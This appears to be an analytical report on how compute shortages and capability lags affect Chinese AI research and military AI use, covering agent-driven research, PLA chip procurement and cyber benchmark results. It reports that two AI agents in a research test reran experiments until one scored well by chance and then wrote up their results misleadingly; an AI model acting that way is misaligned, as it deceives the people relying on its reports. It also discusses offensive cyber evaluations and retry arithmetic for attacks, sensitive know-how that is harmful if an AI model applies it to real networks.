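So far, Chinese developers have lost customers and revenue to the chip shortage, while the effect on their best models has been less visible. That could change as AI agents take over AI research. A developer that uses agents as researchers needs chips to run them, so a chip shortage would also limit how many researchers it has.

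### Agents and their experiments

Automated research needs compute both to run the agents, which read results, propose changes and write code, and to run the experiments they design. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats these as separate inputs because either can run short while the other is plentiful. An agent might write the code for a new training method in ten minutes, then wait three days for 64 chips to test it. A hundred more agents would not shorten the wait, though they might help choose a better experiment.

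Both uses have grown at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day that a person worked in its research organisation. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI can't attribute the increase to the agents alone, because its stock of compute also grew a great deal over the same period. It calls compute "another gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles disappear.

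### The elasticity of substitution

How much a compute shortage slows research depends on how well more or better researchers can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2 and researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-conscious developer raises its compute per researcher by 2%. If σ is close to zero, the developer hardly changes that ratio, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute to be useful.

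Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put σ into a model of AI research. The quality of a developer's algorithms, *A*, improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = θ × *A*^φ × *F*^λ

Here *F* is research effort and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the one before. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for waste when many researchers work in parallel. Effort combines experiment compute, *K*, with research labour, *L*:

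*F* = [γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ sets the importance of compute. *L* includes both people and agents.

As an example, suppose *K* and *L* both equal 1, so that *F* is also 1, and γ is 0.1. Experiment compute then falls tenfold while the human staff stays the same. If σ is 2.58, effort falls to (0.1 × 0.1^0.613 + 0.9)^1.63, or 0.88, so research slows by only 12%. If σ is 0.1, effort falls to 0.13 and research slows almost eightfold. The weight γ also matters, since at 0.5 effort falls to 0.46 even if σ is 2.58.

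This calculation reduces only the compute for experiments, but a developer with a tenth of the chips can also run only a tenth as many agents. The table shows research effort after a tenfold cut in all compute, as a share of effort before the cut.

| Who supplied the research labour | σ = 2.58 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 88% | 13% |
| Half people, half agents | 49% | 13% |
| Agents only | 10% | 10% |

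When agents do all the work, σ makes no difference, because both inputs fall tenfold and so effort does too. The dispute over substitution therefore matters most while people still do much of the research, and total compute becomes more important as they do less. Because some parallel work is wasted, progress slows by less than effort falls. If λ is 0.5, a tenfold drop in effort slows progress by a factor of about three.

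Practice in 2026 was between the first two rows. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

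Whitfill and Wu asked whether self-improving AI could cause explosive progress on a fixed stock of chips. They think it could if σ is above 1, but that below 1 the supply of experiments would limit progress however capable the AI agents became. A high σ would therefore be better for a country short of chips, since its agents could make up for some of the missing experiments.

### What past inventions required

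In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. For each one, he used the original research paper to estimate the number of operations its experiments took and the speed of the hardware.

Many of the inventions took little computation to develop. The experiments for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a machine with eight chips. A single H100 at 40% of its rated speed could repeat them in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 inventions required almost no computation, because they rearranged a calculation without changing its result. Some of these still needed many chips at once. Researchers tested ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training among chips, on hardware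 as fast as 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked which inventions would have been possible under a cap on compute. A cap of eight H100s per developer or a cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, would each have ruled out only about half of them. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. For the same reason, he thinks American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which already have enough hardware for this kind of work.

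But Barnett counted only the experiments that appeared in the papers, and acknowledges that failed attempts may have used much more compute. If 19 of every 20 ideas fail and each takes as much compute to test as the one that works, an invention requires 20 times the compute reported in its paper. Many of the papers also tested their ideas only on small models. Someone still had to find out whether each idea worked at full size, which may have taken more compute than inventing it. The catalogue also leaves out reinforcement learning, on which developers now spend much more than they used to, and the secret methods of the closed American developers.

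The requirements are also rising. Among inventions that used significant computation, the number of operations grew 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware 2.1-fold. On these trends, the median invention of 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations, about a month's work for those chips. That is more than the 760 H100s that a foreign data centre can provide to Chinese companies without a licence under the November 2026 rule, but a tiny share of the chips in China.

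Even in 2028, any large Chinese developer would have enough computing power to produce a typical invention. The chip shortage would limit how many such projects it could run. With 20,000 H100s for experiments, it could finish about 20 a month, while a rival with 200,000 could finish about 200. If most ideas fail, the larger programme will usually find the good ones sooner. Barnett's evidence shows that a country with few chips can still invent, but not that it can invent as fast as a country with many.

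### What developers' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using 27 company-years of data on staff numbers, pay, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If developers responded by buying far more compute per researcher, the two inputs must be good substitutes. This approach gives a σ of 2.58.

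The answer reverses if experiments have to be close to the size of the final training run. Whitfill and Wu then replace *K* with the number of near-frontier experiments a developer can afford,

*E* = *x* × (research compute) / (training compute)

where *x* measures how well small experiments predict large ones. If a run a thousandth of the full size is a reliable guide, *x* is 1,000. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay, even as each operation became cheaper. On this version σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers add almost nothing unless they also get more frontier-scale experiments.

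A shortage of compute would then hurt a rival badly. Suppose the leader has 100 units of research compute and uses 10 for its final run, which leaves enough for nine experiments of the same size. A rival with 10 units can match the final run but has no compute left for experiments on how best to do it. If it cuts the final run to one unit, it can also run nine experiments, but all of its runs are a tenth the size of the leader's. The better small experiments predict the results of large ones, the less severe this tradeoff is.

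Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the lower estimate "badly wrong". The higher estimate falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently, which would make compute and labour weak complements. All the data date from before agents did much research.

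The assumed ratio of one to three looks doubtful given other accounts of OpenAI's spending. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about $500 million of the $5 billion the company spent on research compute in 2024, a ratio of nine to one in the opposite direction. Part of the disagreement may come from definitions, since Epoch AI counts only the run that produced each released version and leaves out the trial runs that developers use to prepare for it.

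OpenAI's spending is some evidence against the view that a few chips are enough. The company could have hired more researchers, but it chose to spend nine times as much on exploration and related work as on its final runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research and development compute then grew to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but its development as a whole probably used more compute. We can't tell from spending how much slower OpenAI would have been with half the experiments, because a company competing to release models first will pay for many experiments that bring its next model forward by only a few days.

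### Automated research in 2026

More recent evidence comes from developers whose agents already do research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November covers the company's agents up to October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's main figures. Without human help, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over, so part of the gain may not come from better models.

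The agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. They completed 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs and serves models.

This help uses a lot of compute. The median researcher's agents used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and a 90th-percentile researcher's agents used $23,000. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, these sums would rent 50 and about 480 H100s around the clock. The true numbers of chips are lower because list prices include a profit, but a laboratory with 1,000 researchers could plausibly need tens of thousands of chips for its agents alone.

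Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* shows how fast this demand has been growing. At that rate, a rival that can support only a tenth of OpenAI's agent use is a little over three months behind. The rate can't last, because the world's AI compute doubles only every seven months. Once agent use grows only as fast as compute, the same tenfold shortage puts the rival almost two years behind.

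OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. The higher figure for headcount suggests that compute is the scarcer input at OpenAI. If losing the best agents is about as bad for a team as losing 30% of its compute, a rival with a tenth of the compute probably loses more from its shortage of chips than from the quality of its agents.

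METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the effect on progress itself by examining internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks. It found that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 if METR includes other developers' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

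METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Better agents should not have helped so much if experiment compute were already a hard limit, so the finding is evidence against a very low σ. But Anthropic has far more compute than any Chinese start-up and was adding more. A company with a tenth as much might reach the limit much sooner.

Agents did less impressively on open-ended research in a test by Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a way of improving a model after pretraining. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

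Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and the figure was only 15% at equal running times. Sol seems to have achieved this gain by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and both wrote up their results misleadingly.

Eight chips could supply 3,000 chip-hours in about 16 days, so almost any AI laboratory could run a project of this size. More chips would have allowed more runs, but the agents had no good ideas to test. As long as agents lack good ideas, a large stock of compute can't replace skilled researchers on open-ended work, and a country with strong researchers and few chips is at less of a disadvantage. This may change soon. Owen and Bye note that the models scored far better than models from a year earlier would have.

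### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Mathematics provides the clearest case of volume producing a frontier result. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years for a single agent.

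If the work divided perfectly, a tenth of the agents would have needed 880 hours, or about 37 days. They might have needed less, because agents who work in parallel repeat one another's attempts. A λ below 1 represents this repetition in the model above and in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Cutting the number of agents tenfold multiplies the time by 10^λ, so with a λ of 0.5 the smaller team would finish in about 12 days. The smaller team would also lose no time on steps that have to wait for others. If those steps took 44 of the 88 hours and the rest of the work divided perfectly, it would need about 20 days in all.

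The rival might also have needed longer than 37 days. A large team can pursue unlikely approaches that a small one would drop, and one agent's partial result can help another complete a failed attempt. Outside ideas matter too. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a colleague, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If he is right, the agents had less searching to do than one would assume from how many there were. A weaker model might not have found the proof with any number of agents, in which case the rival's problem would be the quality of its model.

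A month's delay on one famous theorem is tolerable, but the delays add up when there are many problems to solve. At the same rates, ten such problems would take the leader 37 days and the rival a year. The rival can come close to matching any single result by putting all its agents on it, but it can't keep up across the whole research programme.

The agents could do this almost entirely through inference, since a proof needs no training runs. If the same 10,000 agents did AI research, they might spend much of their time waiting for experiments, because that work usually requires training runs.

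### What a six-week delay costs

Anthropic recently delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh. Because the company is keeping its chips, the decision is relevant to how postponing a final run affects research. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effects, which Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model for similar calculations in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

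| Change | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
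| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Postponing the run delays progress so little because research continues in the meantime. Agents based on existing models keep working, and experiments keep producing better methods, which the delayed run can use when it starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay to progress, but even a week would be short compared with the six-week wait.

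Chips don't stand idle when a company restricts work on some of its models. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. In the following week, the compute it allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed compute went to work on other models.

A frontier capability lag of six weeks would therefore matter very little for automated research if the follower had as much compute as the leader. A compute shortage, by contrast, would reduce the number of experiments and agents the follower could run every day. On this model, a rival would be much better off starting its main run late than doing all its research with a tenth of the chips. Lifland similarly prefers caps on research compute to rules that block models above a certain capability level.

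But the quality of the agents also matters a lot in the same model. Keeping each new AI model out of research for 14 days delays progress more than a single six-week delay to pretraining, because researchers then always work with slightly worse agents. Gould and Bostock find that each day of waiting delays superintelligence by more than two days. A Chinese developer whose best agents are permanently six months behind faces a similar problem. Extending the results to a six-month wait would give a delay of up to a year, though Gould and Bostock tested no wait that long, and the delay added per day falls as the wait gets longer. A lasting capability lag in research agents therefore adds to the harm from a shortage of chips.

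All these figures come from a model with uncertain inputs, and Lifland describes the ranges around his median waiting periods as wide. The figures follow from the model's assumptions about how experiments and agents drive progress, so they are not separate evidence for those assumptions.

### How far a follower can copy

Suppose a rival has equally good researchers and acquires the same amounts of compute as the leader, but 20 months later. If it learned nothing from the leader, its progress would also lag by 20 months, whatever the values of σ, φ and λ. China's stock of compute was about 20 months behind America's at the end of 2025, yet its best models trail by only four to eight months. On this rough comparison, copying the leader and concentrating chips on a few models together save Chinese developers about a year.

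The gap should also widen if the rival's stock of compute grows more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI can complete and finds that its growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, task length does too. China's compute grew by a factor of about 1.7 in 2026, against a recent world average of 3.3. Measured in logarithms, that is 44% of the world's rate. Chinese models would then improve less than half as fast as the world's if their developers had to discover everything themselves. Benchmark results show no such difference, which is further evidence that these developers learn a lot from others.

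Copying a method takes far fewer resources than discovering it, but a follower still needs people or agents able to implement it and enough chips for a few failed attempts. Owen and Bye repeated their test with newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of the method from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original result.

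Followers can learn from a released model's answers and from published papers, but they have no access to the leader's failed experiments or to the agents it uses in-house. Leaders have also become more careful about what they disclose. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Automation may help leaders keep such secrets, because an agent does not take its ideas to a new employer, as a researcher can. OpenAI's staff told interviewers that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped to generate key ideas behind the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra.

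Copying also takes time, and the faster the leader improves, the further ahead it gets in that time. By the estimate discussed earlier, a follower that understands a new method on the day of its release still needs about three months to train its own model. If the leader now improves 1.9 times as fast as before, it makes as much progress in those three months as it used to make in nearly six. The follower may stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows. It could shorten the three months by training on more chips at once, if it had them.

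## Military records and cyber tests: which lag limits armed forces?

An army mostly uses models that someone else has trained, so it does not need to run thousands of research experiments. A compute volume lag therefore mainly limits how many copies of a model it can run, while a frontier capability lag limits how good each copy is. Which lag matters more depends on the task.

### What each military use needs

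| Use | What runs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and sensors | A small model on board | Neither lag: battery power, weight, jamming |
| Intelligence processing | One model over a very large flow of data | Number of copies, if the model is large |
| Planning support | A few copies of a strong model | Quality of the model, and officers' trust in it |
| Cyber attack | A strong model working for hours on one network | Quality of the model |
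| Cyber defence | A strong model checking many systems repeatedly | Both |

A drone has to recognise and follow objects using an onboard processor powered by the drone's battery, often while an enemy jams its radio link. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation study, reports that experts at a Chinese army academy thought DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles and the "more compact" V3 better suited. But both models have 671 billion parameters, so neither would fit on a small drone. The experts may have meant one of the much smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

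The controls barely restrict the chips aboard a drone. A processor that performs 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 800, far below the threshold of 4,800. A better large model can still help indirectly, for example by labelling the images that engineers use to train the drone's small model.

In intelligence processing, the number of chips needed depends as much on the size of the model as on the amount of data. Suppose a state analyses one frame per second from each of a million cameras. An ordinary object-detection model takes about 100 billion operations per frame, so roughly 250 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could do the work. A model the size of Kimi K3 that turned each frame into 1,000 tokens would need about 525,000 H100s, more than a quarter of the computing power in China at the end of 2025. A sensible operator would run the small model on every frame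 and send only the unusual ones to the large model, so the compute volume lag would determine how many unusual frames the large model could analyse.

Planning support needs far fewer copies, because a headquarters makes only so many decisions a day. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, according to a Reuters review reprinted in the Taipei Times (2025). They said human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. Forty-eight hours is about 17 seconds per scenario, so the assessments can't have been very deep. At the claimed speed of about 208 scenarios a second, a model of K3's size writing 500 tokens on each would need about 1,700 H200s. A conventional simulation probably did most of the assessment.

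### What Chinese military buyers have asked for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its requests to suppliers, and several research groups have collected them. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gathered the largest collection of AI requests, with more than 9,000 unclassified requests from 2023 and 2024. They read a large subset by hand.

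The requests cover every use in the table above. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted to find submarines in sonar data, track at least 350 vehicles at once, or forecast political unrest from news and social media. Some projects to map ocean noise and temperature included requests for extra storage and computing power, which suggests that compute volume was a concern there. Probasco and colleagues add that the PLA values decision-support systems partly to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. If those weaknesses are real, its officers may struggle to notice when a weaker model is wrong.

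Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the requests were for experiments and prototypes. They did not count requests by task, because many were vague or covered several tasks, so the collection does not show how much of the PLA's interest went to drones and how much to planning.

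Buyers mention DeepSeek more than any other model. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. Cheung and Lau found dozens of notices in six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools. The same platform posts about 25,000 notices a day for all kinds of goods, or some 4.5 million in six months, so these notices are a tiny part of military purchasing. They also can't include every use, since a unit with its own computers can download an open-weight model without a tender.

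The records on chips are more specific. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Specific chip models appear in over 540 of them, including the A100 in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from CSET, and Exovera's *China’s Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* describe individual requests, as does The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), which draws on WireScreen's records.

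| Buyer | Hardware or service | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics department of the Central Military Commission, January 2025 | 1 server with 8 H100s | Exovera |
| PLA research laboratory, May 2025 | 16 H100s, to run DeepSeek and Qwen models | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Cyber unit in Beijing, January 2024 | 4 servers with A100s | The New York Times |
| PLA unit, July 2024 | 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, with access to V100s or A100s | McFaul and Bresnick |
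| Joint Logistics Support Force | Rented chip time worth 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) | WireScreen |
| National University of Defense Technology | A cluster of 474 servers for 396 million yuan ($55 million) | WireScreen |

Even the largest of these purchases is small by the standards of an AI company. At $2 per H100-hour, the logistics force's contract would pay for about 160 H100s for a year. The university's cluster cost about $116,000 per server, less than a third of the price used earlier for an eight-chip server, so its servers probably contain older chips or fewer of them.

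A deliberately high estimate is that the military bought about 12,400 H100s in seven years. This assumes that each of the 540 records that name a chip stands for 16 H100s, and that the university's servers held eight H100s each. The total is 0.7% of the computing power in China at the end of 2025. Secret purchases could make it much higher, and the estimate leaves out Huawei's chips.

Universities buy restricted chips too. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington organisation that traces illicit networks, found contracts for at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The stated purposes included medical AI and a communications platform. Many of the buyers have ties to the defence industry, but this does not prove that any particular chip was used for military work. C4ADS warns in its full report (2026) that its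 findings almost certainly understate the trade.

### What a tender cannot prove

An award notice is somewhat stronger evidence than a request because it shows that a supplier won the work, not only that someone wanted a product. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* found 2,857 AI-related awards to 1,560 organisations in the same two years as the 9,000 requests. Dividing awards by requests would not give a success rate, since the PLA may not publish every award.

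Neither kind of notice shows that the product arrived or worked. The New York Times notes that WireScreen's records document suppliers' agreements to deliver, but not the deliveries. McFaul and Bresnick say they can't assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips from their documents.

Patents have a similar weakness. Over two years, Reuters found 35 patent applications that referred to A100s and 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend chips, all from the military's defence university and seven other defence-linked universities. The researchers could have bought those A100s before October 2022, and a patent does not require a working product.

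The records do show that the controls hindered the military. According to WireScreen, some tenders failed and suppliers ran short. One of the main research institutes of the PLA's cyber warfare branch, the Cyberspace Force, had to relist bids for American hardware in another form. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, told The New York Times that the military lowered some technical requirements, used new intermediaries and took about a year to adapt. A senior colonel at the defence university had earlier told Reuters that the restrictions affected its AI research "to some degree".

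McFaul and Bresnick argue that the controls also work indirectly. The PLA uses models from commercial developers, so anything that slows those developers will eventually slow the PLA. This reasoning is sound, but the evidence on releases and benchmarks suggests that the controls have so far delayed the best Chinese models by a month or two at most. The indirect delay to the PLA's models would be equally short.

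### The joint test of Kimi K3

Outsiders can measure the quality of Chinese models better for cyber operations than for any other military use. In July 2026 CAISI and the British AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its parameters. One test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on known software flaws, and a model earns credit for each stage it reaches in exploiting them. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table combines the AISI and CAISI results with the American average on ExploitBench from The Decoder.

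| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks taken to the most severe level | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3 therefore trailed the American models by much more in cyber skills than its general scores would suggest. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of such work for another model to train on. If so, American companies' filters explain more of the gap than a shortage of chips does. This is conjecture, since nobody outside Moonshot knows what was in K3's training data.

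K3 completed the whole path in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can do so, but its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had planted a route through it. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

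If an operator can try again after each failure, running more copies can make up for a less reliable model. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance that each one succeeds. A model that succeeds 10% of the time needs 22 attempts to reach a 90% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds 65% of the time needs three. AISI estimates that one run of this length costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, so 22 runs would cost about $1,000.

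But against a real network, each failure gives the defenders a chance to notice the attack, and attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reason. Running more copies also doesn't help when a model's chance of success is close to zero, as K3's may be at the most severe level of ExploitBench. So for attacks on well-defended networks, the frontier capability lag matters more than the number of chips.

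### How many months behind in cyber

Britain's AISI converts such scores into a lag in months by finding the earlier closed model that performs most like each new open one. In its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short single-skill tasks as models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. These two results give the estimate of four to seven months mentioned earlier. AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and says its set-up probably underestimated the open models slightly.

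Later tests are consistent with the estimate. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks with better security (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The lag is about four months, or five if counted to November, when K3.1 Pro's parameters were published. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, uses a separate index and puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

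Tests by the security company Irregular also show Chinese models following American ones. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on Irregular's set of multi-stage attack scenarios. American models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to do so, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once by late October. Irregular thinks the remaining gap lies less in security knowledge than in the ability to keep a long operation on course.

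Even a steady lag in months can leave a large gap in capability. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Anthropic's June model completed AISI's hardest network. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that both OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, its hardest network at the time, in every completed run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. When one model generation raises the success rate from zero to nearly 100%, a country four months behind may be unable to enter a network that the leader can enter reliably.

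### Can a state simply reserve chips for its army?

The argument against worrying about volume is that armies need few chips and governments can take what they need. Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that China's own chips cover every military need, with millions to spare. Nvidia has a reason to say this because it wants to sell chips to China, but the procurement records support his claim. If military units want eight or 16 chips at a time, a national stock equal to 1.9 million H100s will be enough for them, no matter how much smaller it is than the American stock.

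The same records suggest that Beijing has not been reserving chips in this way, at least not American ones. A unit with priority access to the national stock would have little reason to tender publicly for one server or to buy through shell companies. In an emergency, the government could requisition whole data centres, and switching them to military use might take only hours because an operator only has to load different software.

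But several military jobs have no natural upper limit on the computing they can use. Searching an ocean for ships takes more chips as the number of images grows, and continuous surveillance requires repeating that search. Defending a country's software may be the largest job, because an attacker needs only one flaw in an important system, so defenders have to check every system and recheck it after each update.

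Suppose China reserves 5% of the computing power it has at the end of 2025, or 95,000 H100-equivalents, for military and security work. Suppose also that all this work uses a model the size of Kimi K3, which produces 1,000 tokens per second on 16 H200s under the middle assumption used earlier. The loads in the table are invented.

| Job | Assumed load | H200s needed | Share of the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
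| Planning support | 2,000 agents at 20 tokens per second | 640 | 0.7% |
| Reading intercepted and public text | 50,000 agents at 20 tokens per second | 16,000 | 17% |
| Checking the software of 100,000 organisations | 100 million tokens per organisation each week | 265,000 | 280% |

The reserve easily covers the first two jobs. The chips left over could check all 100,000 organisations in about three and a half weeks, instead of one week, so a new flaw would stay open much longer on average. The United States, with 14.4 million H100-equivalents, could do all three jobs with 39% of a 5% reserve.

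Beijing could do the same by raising its reserve to 15%, but it would take the additional chips from companies' customers and researchers, and the loss of research compute would slow the next generation of models. Priority allocation therefore protects the army's small jobs almost completely, but for large jobs it only shifts the shortage to companies.

The result depends strongly on the assumed speed. At the optimistic 7,600 tokens per second, the software checks would need 35,000 chips and fit within the reserve. At 147 tokens per second, they would need 1.8 million, nearly all of China's chips. A defender could also save chips by giving routine checks to a smaller model. But the example assumes that China's model finds flaws as well as the American one. If it missed some that the best American models could find, more checking might not reveal them.

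### Slow adoption

Both lags matter less if an army takes years to put a new model to use. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute argues in The Washington Times (2026) that China's main constraints are now electricity, data centres, networks and the organisational ability to fit AI into real operations. He thinks trained models can run on weaker chips as long as there are enough of them. Having enough chips is itself a matter of compute volume, but he is right that better chips do little to ease the constraints he lists.

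DeepSeek's history in the PLA suggests how long military adoption takes. The company released R1 in January 2025, and by March the PLA was reportedly using its models in non-combat roles, according to FDD's *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025), a brief by a Washington think tank. Seven months later, Cheung and Lau still described adoption as "nascent", with some military institutions in favour and others sceptical. The sceptics' complaints included erratic response times, results that changed when the network was under strain, and tests too small to support firm conclusions, none of which a newer model would necessarily fix.

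Suppose Chinese models are six months behind and the PLA takes 18 months to bring a new one into service, while the American military takes 30. China's forces would then be using models equal to the American frontier of 24 months ago, and American forces would be using models from 30 months ago. The PLA would field the better model despite the lag. The 18 and 30 months are illustrative. But the PLA's three-to-six-month deadlines for prototypes are about as long as the frontier capability lag, so one delayed project can set a military back by as much time as the lag does.

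Cyber units are the exception because they already work on computers, have no vehicle to redesign and can start testing an open-weight model the day they download it. A lag of four to seven months therefore does limit them.

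## Deterrence analysis: what each side would infer from each lag

Deterrence means discouraging a rival from taking an action. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), separates deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. Denial persuades the rival that the action will fail, as when a country arms a threatened ally. Punishment persuades it that even success would leave it worse off, as when a government threatens sanctions. Both require a way to detect the action, the means to respond, and a rival who believes the response will come.

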